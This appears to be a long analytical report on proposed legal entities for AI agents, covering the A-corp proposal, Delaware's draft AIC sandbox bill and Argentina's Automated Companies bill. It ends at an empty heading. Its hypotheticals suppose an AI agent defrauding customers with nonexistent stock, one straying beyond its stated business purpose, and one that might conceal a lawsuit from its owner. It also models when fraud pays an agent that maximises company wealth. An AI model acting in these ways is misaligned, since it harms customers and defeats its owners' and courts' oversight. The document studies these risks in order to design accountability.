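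Arbel and colleagues argue that an A-corp can work with either attitude if all the copies are in the same A-corp. But an owner who wanted to limit her losses would have a reason to put them in separate ones. They expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this, and note that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. The AT&T comparison is less reassuring for small online businesses, since an LLC is cheap to form and Meow already recommends one for each AI agent that earns revenue.

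### A fraud claim against a thinly funded A-corp

Suppose Ruth puts $5,000 into an A-corp and tells its AI agent to sell used lenses. The agent runs out of stock, then sells 40 nonexistent lenses at $500 each, for $20,000 in total. It spends $15,000 on advertising and computing power and pays Ruth a $4,000 dividend. By the time the customers complain, the company has $6,000 left.

The customers could easily find the defendant, because every order would carry the A-corp's credentials and they could use the registry to trace those to the company. Investigators could also use it to identify Ruth if they needed her name. The company could not shift the blame to one copy of its AI agent.

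Ruth's customers would find it harder to prove fraud, which normally requires a defendant to have known that a statement was false, or not to have cared whether it was true. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a set of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the software a legal person. The customers could avoid the question of intent by suing for breach of contract, since they paid for lenses and received none.

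If they won a judgment for the full $20,000, the company's $6,000 would give them $150 each. A court would probably also make Ruth return the $4,000 dividend, because the company paid it when it could not cover its debts. That would raise the total to $250 each, half of what they had lost.

For the other half, the customers would need a claim against Ruth personally. She would be liable if she had told the AI agent to invent the stock, and perhaps if she had ignored a series of complaints. Otherwise, they could ask the court to pierce the veil. Arbel and colleagues list inadequate funding as one ground for doing so and want courts to be aggressive with A-corps. American courts are now usually reluctant to pierce the veil on that ground alone.

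A lack of money also weakens the deterrent. Suppose the AI agent acts only to maximise the company's expected wealth, and a court would award triple damages of $60,000, as some American consumer laws allow. The table compares Ruth's company with one that starts with $100,000, leaving out what the agent spends.

| What happens | Starts with $5,000 | Starts with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays honest | $5,000 | $100,000 |
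| It commits the fraud and nobody catches it | $25,000 | $120,000 |
| It commits the fraud and the court awards $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Fraud pays if the chance of getting caught is below | 80% | 33% |

Ruth's company can't lose more than it has, so most of the $60,000 penalty has no effect on it. A 50% chance of getting caught would deter the AI agent in the richer company but not the one in Ruth's. Arbel and colleagues' argument about incentives therefore depends on A-corps having enough assets to lose, which their proposal doesn't guarantee.

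### Registers, bonds and AI managers

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-level register that deals with money more directly. Basic registration gives an AI agent a unique identifier. Standard registration creates a "legal-governance object" with defined attributes and rewards the registrant with legal protections. Full registration also requires the registrant to post a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available for claims, and to adopt a Ricardian contract for resolving disputes.

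Limited liability is the incentive to register, and courts could pierce the corporate veil if somebody abused it. But if the protections at the standard level include limited liability, a registrant could get it without setting aside any money for victims. A $20,000 bond would refund every one of Ruth's customers.

Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover AI agents, and thinks the system could then sustain itself without government mandates. Arbel and colleagues are more pessimistic about voluntary schemes, with good reason, since a fraudster has little to gain from registering. Werbach would also build the register on a blockchain, but Arbel and colleagues see the anonymity of many blockchain systems as a drawback.

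Robert Rhee's proposal in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* differs from both because the AI itself would become a legal person. It could then manage a firm that somebody else owned, as one company can manage another today. Rhee would allow this only once AI had self-awareness and humanlike general intelligence. He would bar AI from managing corporations and very large firms, and suggests limits of $10 billion in assets and 5,000 employees.

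Rhee recognises that an AI manager with no assets would be a "dead end of liability". He thinks making the firm liable for everything its AI manager does may be the fairest answer, but worries that owners would then avoid using AI managers. Insurance might not be enough either, because insurers have little experience of such claims and would have to guess at the price.

He prefers to combine insurance with a compensation fund, which firms would have to pay into before they could use an AI manager. Either a single firm or all such firms together could finance the fund. A shared fund would be more likely to cover a large claim, but careful firms would pay for careless ones unless contributions depended on each firm's record.

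Rhee's other conditions are federal registration and a rule that a majority of a firm's other managers or members can always remove the AI. He wants federal control because states might compete for fees by granting AI personhood too readily. The removal rule is sensible for an ordinary firm, but it would be useless in a zero-member LLC with no other manager, because nobody could vote.

### Limited personhood and registration without it

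Other writers would give AI systems only the legal capacities that serve a practical purpose, whether or not the systems deserve moral consideration. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) surveys several versions of this idea. Researchers at Google DeepMind describe personhood as a "flexible bundle of obligations" that could be useful for an "orphan AI" whose owner has disappeared. Baeyaert would recognise AI systems only in certain high-risk settings and keep humans ultimately responsible. Hadfield and Koh note that if victims could sue an AI agent directly, the agent would also need assets that a court could seize.

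Brensing's own plan uses two companies. An AI system would run an operating company with a limited purpose, under a holding company that humans controlled and that bore the ultimate liability. Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU. This arrangement would closely resemble an ordinary parent company and its subsidiary. If the holding company also had limited liability, neither company might have enough money to compensate a victim.

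Many of the benefits claimed for these proposals don't require a new kind of legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person or company, and having software check every action against the applicable rules. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) and an article in AI Frontiers also recommend registering AI agents so that victims can trace the people responsible. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics of delegating work and also recommends keeping AI agents visible and humans liable without creating a new entity.

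Any of these could solve the thin identity problem about as well as an A-corp. The distinctive argument for the A-corp is therefore that it would let the law influence AI agents directly. Brensing similarly objects to Kolt's approach on the grounds that identifying a human achieves little if no human really made the decision. Even then, somebody usually chose to start the system.

### Somebody for the court to question

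The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". Her examples include Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and the waqf, an Islamic charitable endowment. When an idol owns a temple's land, for example, the human who manages it can lose the post for stealing the rent.

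AI agents reverse this arrangement, because they can act but have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for them. Making such a system a legal person would give the victim a defendant to name in a lawsuit, but not a representative, assets or a way to make the system stop.

Rajagopalan distinguishes three situations. In the simplest, one firm builds and uses the AI agent. In another, the developer and the user are separate but known. In the hardest, nobody can identify either. She tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability in each situation, and finds that all five fail in the hardest one because there is nobody to hold responsible.

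She would borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and haulage firms. An AI agent would need registration, identification, verification, proof that it could pay for harm, and records covering its whole lifecycle, and the authorities would need a way to suspend it. These rules could leave Ruth's customers better off than an A-corp would, because somebody would have to arrange the money to pay for harm before the first sale.

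The A-corp meets part of Rajagopalan's objection because it has a named owner, can hold assets, and has credentials that the authorities could cancel. But its owner isn't an officeholder, so Ruth could own an A-corp without any duty to run it or explain its decisions. If a court ordered it to stop selling lenses, the AI agent would hold the key, and the court would have to order Ruth to replace the agent or get the registry to shut the company out. Requiring one human officer would fill this gap, but that person would have to supervise the business, and avoiding supervision was the A-corp's attraction.

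Neither approach does much about an AI agent that never registers. Broughel criticises a similar plan, which borrows Rajagopalan's comparison with ships, and notes that the law can't impose a duty on an AI agent with nobody behind it. The duty falls on the firms the agent deals with, such as sellers of computing power and payment companies. They would have to check many honest customers to catch a few unregistered AI agents, which could still look for a less careful supplier abroad.

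### Hiding behind the company

Critics also worry that people would use a new entity to avoid blame. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that personhood could let them "hide behind synthetic fronts". In his example, a driverless car is a legal person, and after a crash its manufacturer could say that the car should pay. That would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. An opinion article in Undark (2026) makes a similar point about people and institutions "delegating their own answerability to a bot".

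Chesterman would instead require developers to keep their code traceable, supervise their systems and have money available for claims. He doesn't rule out companies designed for AI systems, as long as any limit on liability is transparent and subject to the rules for other companies. The A-corp could meet that condition because its owner must disclose her identity and courts could pierce the corporate veil. Undark recommends giving each AI agent a precise list of what it may do, to whom and with which data. An A-corp's tokens could record such a list.

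*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the people who proposed the A-corp, answers the objection more directly. It responds in part to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's criticism of a bill in Argentina. The post agrees that personhood would be dangerous if nobody could see who was behind it, but argues that registration, disclosure and revocable credentials would make it "a leash".

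That reply depends on the register being accurate. Arbel and colleagues describe in detail how software would verify an AI agent's credentials, but say much less about checking the owner. A nominee could presumably own an A-corp on paper, so the victim might quickly find a human, but not the one who profited.

Limited liability is harder to defend. Arbel and colleagues argue that if Ruth could not reasonably have prevented the fraud, making her pay would be unfair and would deter nothing. But she could have avoided using the AI agent or used it for fewer sales, and she is more likely to consider those options if she must pay for the harm it causes. Making her pay would also compensate the customers, who had even less control over the agent than she did.

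If experience shows that victims too often go unpaid, Arbel and colleagues would let courts pierce the veil more readily and, as a last resort, remove limited liability from A-corps altogether. Ruth would then owe her customers whatever the company could not pay. She would probably choose an ordinary LLC instead, unless the law required her AI agent to work through an A-corp.

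## What would Delaware's artificial intelligence company be?

The artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would be a Delaware company with an AI agent as its legal manager and a single owner, who would have to keep enough money in it. It has a 36-page draft bill, unlike the A-corp, which is an academic proposal. Under the draft, AICs could at first exist only in a temporary, supervised trial, and could do business only with other organisations. As of December 2026, nobody has introduced the bill, so no AIC exists.

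### From a resolution to a draft

In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed House Joint Resolution 7, which asked the state's AI Commission to draft a law for an "AI sandbox" by January 2026. In a sandbox, regulators temporarily relax some rules so that businesses can test something under supervision. Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) lists healthcare, chemicals and biotechnology among the fields the sandbox might cover. The *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a sandbox subcommittee under Patrick Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur, and a separate working group under the Secretary of State.

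The result was a draft dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It is narrower than the announcement suggested, because a business could enter the sandbox only to test an AI agent that runs an artificial intelligence company (AIC).

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the bill's main drafter, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do. When asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and that he doubted any company would try it.

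In April, the investor Mark Cuban posted on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that tracks the value of ordinary money. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative. The draft is much more restrictive than Cuban's idea because a committee would have to approve every AIC.

### Getting into the sandbox

Suppose Ruth wants an AI agent to buy and sell used camera equipment through an AIC. She couldn't apply in her own name, because only an entity organised under Delaware law is eligible. Her LLC would have to apply and would then become the AIC's only member. The draft's provisions on AICs also let an individual be the member, but this would matter only if the legislature later allowed AICs outside the sandbox.

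The LLC would have to describe the test and its risks, explain how it would wind the business down, prove that both it and the AIC had enough capital, and swear that it could shut the AI agent off. It could also list state laws it wanted to be exempt from. The agency that administers a rule could veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer-protection laws would always apply. Callahan told Spotlight Delaware that he couldn't foresee which exemptions businesses would want.

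The Secretary of State's office would review the application within 10 business days, and a committee of ten voting members would normally decide within 30 calendar days. The Secretary of State would chair the committee and appoint two other members, and the governor would appoint four. The other three members would be the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission. Six votes would be enough for any decision, so the Secretary and the six appointees could outvote the other three.

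A rejected applicant could not appeal. The Secretary could suspend an AIC or order its dissolution on reasonable grounds to believe that its owner was about to break the law or do something "harmful to the interests of this State". The owner could appeal to the committee, which the Secretary chairs, but could not then appeal to a court. A constitutional challenge would probably still be possible. There are good reasons to act quickly when an AI agent is causing damage, but they don't explain why a rejected applicant could not appeal.

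Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole sandbox would close after 30, so only companies that registered in the first six months could run a full-length test. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. But the Act could expire before the report was due, because it would lapse 36 months after enactment and the sandbox might take six months to open.

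The public would learn little in the meantime, because records that a business gave the committee would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, identifies this exemption as the proposal's main transparency problem. It would cover periodic reports on the tests, and passing a complaint to another agency wouldn't make it public. The committee could publish interim results but wouldn't have to. A supplier could therefore look up an AIC's certificate but probably couldn't find out whether other suppliers had complained about the company.

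### A company with software as its manager

The table compares an ordinary Delaware LLC with an AIC in the sandbox.

| | Delaware LLC | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One or more people or entities | Exactly one Delaware entity, which cannot be another AIC |
| Manager | The members, or a manager they choose | An AI agent |
| Capital | No minimum | A minimum set by the Secretary of State |
| Business | Anything lawful except banking | Only what its statement of purpose covers, and no banking |
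| Owner named in the public certificate | No | Yes |
| Annual state tax | $400 from June 2027 | $1,000 |

The certificate would name Ruth's LLC as the member, but the LLC's own certificate needn't name Ruth. A creditor who searched the public record might therefore find the LLC and not Ruth.

The draft would change the law by making the manager "an agent of the AIC". The software would be a legal agent rather than its user's tool, and could bind the company as Sam could bind Ruth's LLC. The draft counts the AI agent as a "person" only in its role as manager. The AIC would own the cameras and owe the debts, and the AI agent would own nothing.

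The AI agent would have to document every action in a signed record. The member would have to keep the business's records, including all of the AI agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the test ended. These records could be very useful evidence, but some creditors would have three years to sue after an AIC published notice of its dissolution, and by the third year the member might have lawfully deleted the logs.

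The company's operating agreement would also have to summarise the AI agent's "structure, abilities, and training". That is easy for a developer but difficult for Ruth if she uses a commercial model, because she knows only what its developer has published.

Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, "only the member" may bring an action in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, although Zeberkiewicz mentioned filing lawsuits as something AI agents could do. If a customer didn't pay, Ruth's LLC, rather than the AI agent, would apparently have to sue. If the AI agent stopped working, the LLC would have to appoint a replacement within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime.

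### The capital test

An AIC would have to be "adequately capitalized". Let *A* be its total assets, *L* its total liabilities, *C* its cash and very short-term securities, and *M* the minimum set by the Secretary of State. The numerical part of the test is:

*A* > *L* + *M*, and *C* ≥ *M*

The company must also be able to stay in business, have enough capital for its kind of business, and pay its debts on time. The draft gives no figure for *M*.

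Suppose the minimum is $50,000. Ruth's AIC has $60,000 in cash and $80,000 in equipment, and owes $70,000. Its assets of $140,000 exceed the required $120,000 by $20,000, and it has more than enough cash, so it passes.

In March the AI agent sells battery chargers to a camera-hire firm. In May one of the chargers starts a fire, and the firm demands $60,000. This is a contingent liability, because the AIC will owe the money only if the firm wins in court. The draft includes contingent liabilities in *L* but has no rule for valuing them. The table shows what happens if the firm has a one-in-four chance of winning.

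| Treatment of the claim | Liabilities plus minimum | Assets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of it | $180,000 | $140,000 | Fails by $40,000 |
| Count a quarter of it | $135,000 | $140,000 | Passes by $5,000 |
| Leave it out, because the AIC will probably win | $120,000 | $140,000 | Passes by $20,000 |

If the whole claim counts, the AIC fails as soon as the claim arises, even though it hasn't lost a case or spent any money. The member then loses part of their protection for whatever the AI agent does next, until they add more money.

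The member would probably keep its protection for the March sale, because under the draft, what matters is the company's capital at the time of the act that caused the harm. But a claimant could argue that a faulty charger creates a contingent liability from the moment it is sold. If so, the sale could both create a liability and remove the member's protection against it, before Ruth could have known that the company needed more money. A court might well reject this argument, but the draft doesn't rule it out.

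The test would also be hard to monitor. An AI agent that made hundreds of deals a day could pass in the morning and fail by the afternoon. In a later lawsuit, someone might have to reconstruct the company's accounts for a particular hour.

### What the owner would be protected from

Section 81-303 provides the ordinary limited liability of an LLC and adds a protection for the member if the AIC passed the capital test when it acted. A claimant then can't make the member pay solely on the theory that the AIC was the member's instrument or legal agent. That protection matters because the most natural argument against Ruth's LLC is that it chose to put the AI agent to work.

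Failing the test would allow the hire firm to argue that the AIC was only an instrument of Ruth's LLC. The member would not automatically be liable, because the firm would still have to persuade a court.

Even if the AIC had enough capital, the member would be liable if it used the AIC to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft defines that phrase to include conduct that the member should have known was of a prohibited kind. The member would also be liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's statement of purpose. If Ruth's AIC existed to trade camera equipment and its accounts showed that the AI agent had started speculating in cryptocurrency, her LLC would risk liability by ignoring them.

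A separate duty could matter more than any of these exceptions. The member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor can enforce that duty. Suppose the hire firm had claimed $300,000 and won. The AIC would owe $370,000, so it would need more than $420,000 in assets to pass the test, but it has $140,000. Read literally, the draft would make Ruth's LLC contribute just over $280,000, which would be enough for the AIC to pay everyone in full.

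That would leave very little of the AIC's limited liability. Ruth's lawyers would reply that section 81-303 also protects the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". They could add that, for some late claims after an AIC dissolves, the draft limits the member's liability to the assets it received in the dissolution. The legislature should settle this conflict before passing the bill.

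According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, the legal scholar Ann Lipton questions whether the AIC would provide the liability protection its drafters intended. The duty to add capital gives good reason for that doubt. Jenkins objects that nobody should want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed too generous and that its supporters hadn't justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

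Lipton and Baker could both be right, because the company that owns an AIC and the person behind that company would face very different liability. In the sandbox, a victim would face two companies with limited liability, the AIC and its owner, instead of one. The duty to add capital falls on Ruth's LLC, which must show that it has enough money when it applies, but the draft doesn't expressly require it to keep that money afterwards. If the LLC had no money when the judgment arrived, the hire firm could reach Ruth's savings only by proving that she was personally at fault or persuading a court to pierce the LLC's veil.

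### What the AI agent would know and intend

Many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard to prove about software. In the Singapore case about mispriced cryptocurrency, the court looked at what the programmer had known. Section 81-103 of the draft instead presumes that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact the AI agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the AI agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

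If the AI agent that sold 40 out-of-stock lenses had worked for an AIC and sold them to camera shops, the shops could point to its stock list, which showed none left. The court would presume that the company knew this and that the AI agent intended the shops to lose their money. The company would then have to show otherwise.

The presumption about knowledge may be too broad, though. A large language model can derive an enormous amount from its training, perhaps including an obscure report that a certain battery overheats. The AIC would presumably be treated as knowing this even if no human shopkeeper would have known it. The draft doesn't explain what evidence would rebut the presumption. A log showing that the AI agent had looked for safety problems and found none might be enough.

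The presumption about intent could also let insurers refuse claims over accidents, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured person intended. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, a post on a blog about insurance for company directors and officers, says the AIC is arguably "an entirely new challenge" for insurers. Under the draft, an AIC could buy insurance but wouldn't have to.

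Neither presumption applies to the member. A claimant who wanted to show that Ruth's LLC knew about the missing lenses would need other evidence. Anyone who makes a deal with the AIC is deemed to know everything in its public filings. A supplier who sold it mining equipment couldn't claim not to know that its statement of purpose covered only cameras.

### A human to contact, and an owner at all times

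An AIC would need a registered agent that also represented more than 50 ordinary companies. Unlike an LLC with a suitable office, it could not act as its own registered agent, nor could it use a firm that served only AICs. The agent would also need the usual staffed office in Delaware.

The registered agent would have to forward any lawsuit both to the AIC, following instructions for notifying the AI agent, and to a human "member representative". The member would have to report any change to the representative's contact details within five days. An AI agent therefore could not conceal a lawsuit from its owner by ignoring the notice. However, the representative need not own any of the company, so Ruth could choose her bookkeeper.

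The draft would also prevent an AIC from becoming a company without an owner. If Ruth's LLC dissolved or went bankrupt, it would cease to be the AIC's member. With no member, the AIC would dissolve at once, without a 90-day period to find another. The operating agreement could not change this rule. The AIC would continue only to collect what it was owed, pay its debts and close, which a representative of the former member could handle.

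This prevents anyone from using the method Bayern found in LLC law to create an ownerless AIC, but the draft doesn't amend Delaware's LLC Act. It also doesn't stop an LLC that software controls in practice from applying to own an AIC, although the committee could refuse and the application would have to name a human contact.

### No sales to individuals

The AIC's business would be narrower than an ordinary company's. A business may test its idea only with a "counterparty", which the Delaware General Assembly draft defines as an entity, and the draft's definition of an entity expressly excludes individuals.

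Ruth's AIC could therefore sell lenses to a camera shop that was a company, but not to someone buying one for a holiday. It probably couldn't sell to a self-employed wedding photographer either, since a person who trades without forming a company is still an individual. A shop like Andon Market, where most customers are members of the public, couldn't operate as an AIC.

Employment is less clear. Hiring Sam to pack boxes might count as an ordinary business expense rather than part of the test. But if the company was testing an AI agent that managed staff, it would be testing the agent on Sam, who is an individual. A cautious AIC would probably get workers through a staffing firm or an employer of record, both of which are entities. Sam might then do the same job under the same instructions from the AI agent.

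The restriction may be deliberate, since businesses are usually better able than consumers to judge a risky deal. It doesn't fit well with one argument for the bill, though. Callahan told the committee that unaccountable AI agents were a problem for "ordinary Delawareans", who couldn't be an AIC's customers in the sandbox.

They could still be harmed by it. Before dealing with the hire firm, the AIC would have to say that it was part of a temporary test that Delaware didn't endorse, and explain how to complain. A neighbour whose house burned down in the same fire would have received no such warning. The hire firm would have to bring any dispute about the sale in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which decides cases without a jury. The neighbour, who had made no deal with the AIC, could presumably sue elsewhere.

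### The case for testing it

John Nay of Norm Ai and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, made the main public case for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (July 2026). They argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law is ready for them, and that a legal entity would keep a record of its agent's conduct, have capital set aside for its debts, and give victims somebody to sue. They compare the AIC with the public benefit corporation, which was also controversial before many states adopted it. They warn that if the United States doesn't offer such a form, the activity will move abroad and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

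The warning about anonymous networks is the weakest part of their case, because the sandbox is voluntary. Someone who wants to avoid courts has little reason to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

Callahan's example has a similar difficulty, because a business that uses an AI agent is ordinarily responsible for the agent's deals. He told the committee that Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms and that nobody was clearly accountable when the agents' transactions went wrong. If Morgan Stanley moved an agent into an AIC, the customer's contract might be with a company that had much less money than Morgan Stanley.

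It is also unclear why many businesses would apply. Zeberkiewicz said the incentive was to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. But an LLC already has that shield, and Ruth can let an AI agent make her LLC's decisions without setting aside any capital. An AIC would exempt her from some state rules and give her a manager with clear authority and perhaps stronger protection while its capital lasted. In return, she would have to pay a higher tax, make a public statement of purpose and let a regulator inspect her records.

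The sandbox makes more sense as a way to gather evidence. If even 20 companies kept complete logs for two years, legislators could see how often AI agents broke contracts and whether the capital covered the losses. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say the program would leave the General Assembly "a full record" on which to base a permanent law. The public would see much less unless the committee chose to publish detailed results.

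Delaware also has a financial interest in the AIC. Taxes and fees from companies provide more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patibanda-Sanchez said a new type of company could be "a huge benefit". The sandbox would raise little, since 100 AICs would pay $100,000 a year in tax. Any large benefit would depend on her later moving the AIC into permanent law, which she has said is the aim.

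### Norm Ai's role

Norm Ai sells software that helps businesses comply with rules. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that Delaware was developing its framework for working with the industry through a public-private partnership "led by Norm Ai". Norm Ai's website introduced their article as an announcement of that partnership.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) points out a conflict of interest, because Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez, who would run the scheme, wrote the case for it with the founder of a firm that helped design it. The Secretary would have a great deal of power over AICs, and would chair the committee, appoint two of its members, set the minimum capital and decide when to suspend a company.

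A company that must log every action, stay within a stated purpose and monitor its capital continuously would be a natural customer for compliance software, but the draft doesn't mention Norm Ai or require anyone to buy its products. The draft also contains no rule to prevent committee members from having a financial interest in the applicants or their suppliers, although the state's general ethics rules might apply. A short clause could fix this, and Delaware could also publish its agreement with Norm Ai.

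### Questions from Congress

On 26 October 2026 Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about the AIC, including any safety assessments and details of the industry's involvement. The committee's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, announced an investigation into the plan's "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". Comer warned that the investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI, according to TechSpot.

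Comer argued that the AIC would help its human owners escape liability for reckless or harmful acts by AI. He also feared that companies were using state initiatives to shape the rules against their competitors, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an Ars Technica report. In his first objection, Comer overlooks how much the draft could require of an AIC's member, though the objection is fairer when applied to the person behind that member. Norm Ai's role is a reason to investigate his second concern, but it isn't evidence that the firm has gained an unfair advantage.

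Meyer's office told Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter. No fuller reply appears to be public.

Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced the draft bill in the General Assembly, and *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies* (Clark, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 1 December. Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, has said that legislators won't consider it until 2027. The June draft leaves the sponsor's name blank.

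Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. If it became law by the end of June 2027, when the legislature's regular session normally ends, the sandbox would have to open by the end of that year.

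## Which other governments would allow companies run by software, and which forbid them?

Outside Delaware, Argentina has gone furthest towards a law for companies run by software. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill for "Automated Companies" that need no staff, though the text keeps more humans in charge than President Javier Milei's publicity suggests. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands already register companies that blockchain programs help to manage. Several American states deny legal personhood to AI systems, but their laws would barely affect an AI-run company, because the legal person is the company rather than the AI.

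### What Argentina's bill allows

The bill would replace the companies law Argentina has had since 1972. Its main aim, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, is to give owners more freedom to set their company's rules by contract. One of the 277 articles in Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) covers Automated Companies. That draft is dated 28 May, the day before the government sent the bill to Congress.

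Under Article 14, a company of any type is an Automated Company if it does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or "human resources" for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its charter and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. Andon Market, the San Francisco shop with an AI manager, wouldn't qualify because it employs shop assistants. A company that paid freelancers to pack its parcels might not qualify either, since the draft doesn't define "human resources" and the term could include freelancers.

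The label gives the company no new powers, because Article 102 lets the administrators of any company use AI to make decisions, whether or not it has staff.

Article 1 of Argentina's draft law requires a company to have one or more persons who commit themselves to contribute something to the business, and nothing in Article 14 makes an AI agent a person. The draft therefore doesn't support the report in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) that AI agents could own a company with "no shareholders at all". Milei has described human shareholders as permitted but not required, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. That is true in the sense that one company can own another. Present law also requires a company to have members, who must be either humans or legal persons that humans represent, according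 to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*.

The general rules also require a human administrator. A company can appoint another company to the post, but that company must choose one human to do the job permanently, and both are liable for what the human does. If there is only one administrator and no internal auditor, the company must also name a substitute.

A founder might be able to get round this by forming a simplified share company (SAS), which the registry would have to register within 24 hours if the papers were in order. The general rules apply to an SAS only where its charter doesn't provide otherwise, so a founder could argue that the charter may replace the administrator with software. Article 102 counts against that reading because it treats AI as something administrators use and must supervise. The draft also describes an SAS's legal representatives as humans.

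### Who would pay for the damage

An Automated Company "answers with its assets" for harm its AI agents cause. The draft sets no minimum for those assets, requires no insurance, and has no capital test like the one in Delaware's draft. Owners can choose any amount of capital, and by default they pay in only 25% of their promised cash at the start.

Suppose Ruth moves to Buenos Aires and forms an Automated Company to sell camera chargers. She promises to contribute the equivalent of $4,000 and pays $1,000 of it. A charger starts a fire that causes $60,000 of damage. The company has $6,000 and no other debts. In a liquidation, Ruth would have to pay the $3,000 she still owed, so the victim would get at most $9,000, or 15% of the loss.

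The victim would need a claim against Ruth herself to recover the other $51,000. If she is the administrator, using AI doesn't excuse her from configuring the system and supervising its results. But Article 101 makes administrators liable only for harm they cause through fault or intent, and it requires reasonable effort, not success. Ruth would probably be liable if she had ignored reports of overheating chargers, but would probably owe nothing if she had checked the supplier's safety certificates and reviewed complaints every week. A judge could also disregard the company if Ruth had used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof that she intended to, but the draft requires courts to use this power restrictively.

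Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) identifies the further difficulty of attributing intention and proving what happened when no human operates the business. The draft has no equivalent of Delaware's presumptions about what an AI agent knows and intends, and doesn't require the company to keep the agent's logs.

In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call Article 14 "A label, not a leash" and complain that the bill lacks registries, digital keys and disclosure of beneficial owners. The complaint about keys is fair, since the word "Automatizada" in a company's name doesn't help a victim identify which company's AI agent broke into a network. The complaint about registries is too strong, because the bill creates a national database and a free public file for every registered company, and the main types of company must publish their founding shareholders' names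 and tax numbers. The bill also bans nominee owners and makes both the nominee and the hidden owner personally liable without limit.

But a shareholder can be another company, and the published notice would then name that company and not the human behind it. Sales of SAS shares are recorded in the company's own register, so the public may see only its first owners. An A-corp's register would also show later owners.

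### The version on a blockchain

The draft also introduces a type of company for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that puts some of its rules into smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. Members usually vote with digital tokens. In the Senate, the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, presented DAOs and Automated Companies as separate, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote*.

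Argentina's DAO could make its decisions wholly autonomously, but one or more humans would have to represent it wherever a human was required. A "promoter" would have to sign its founding document. The software would have to link every token to an identified owner at all times, and a change that removed this check would dissolve the company. If the anti-money-laundering agency supervised the DAO, one of its human representatives would have to be the compliance officer.

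The promoter and the representative would risk less than their titles suggest. The promoter's unlimited liability would cover only the costs and contracts of setting up the DAO, and would end once the DAO is on the register and has taken over those obligations. The Next Web describes this liability as a safeguard and reports critics' worry that it may be too weak once the software makes decisions nobody understands, but it would end well before then. The representative would be liable for deliberate harm, abuse of power, or breaking the law, the charter or instructions, but apparently not for ordinary carelessness. A DAO's representative could therefore face less legal risk than Ruth would as the administrator of an Automated Company, even though the DAO's software would have more freedom.

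The draft does bar a DAO from being the administrator of another company, so nobody could put one in charge of a thousand ordinary companies.

### Milei and Harari

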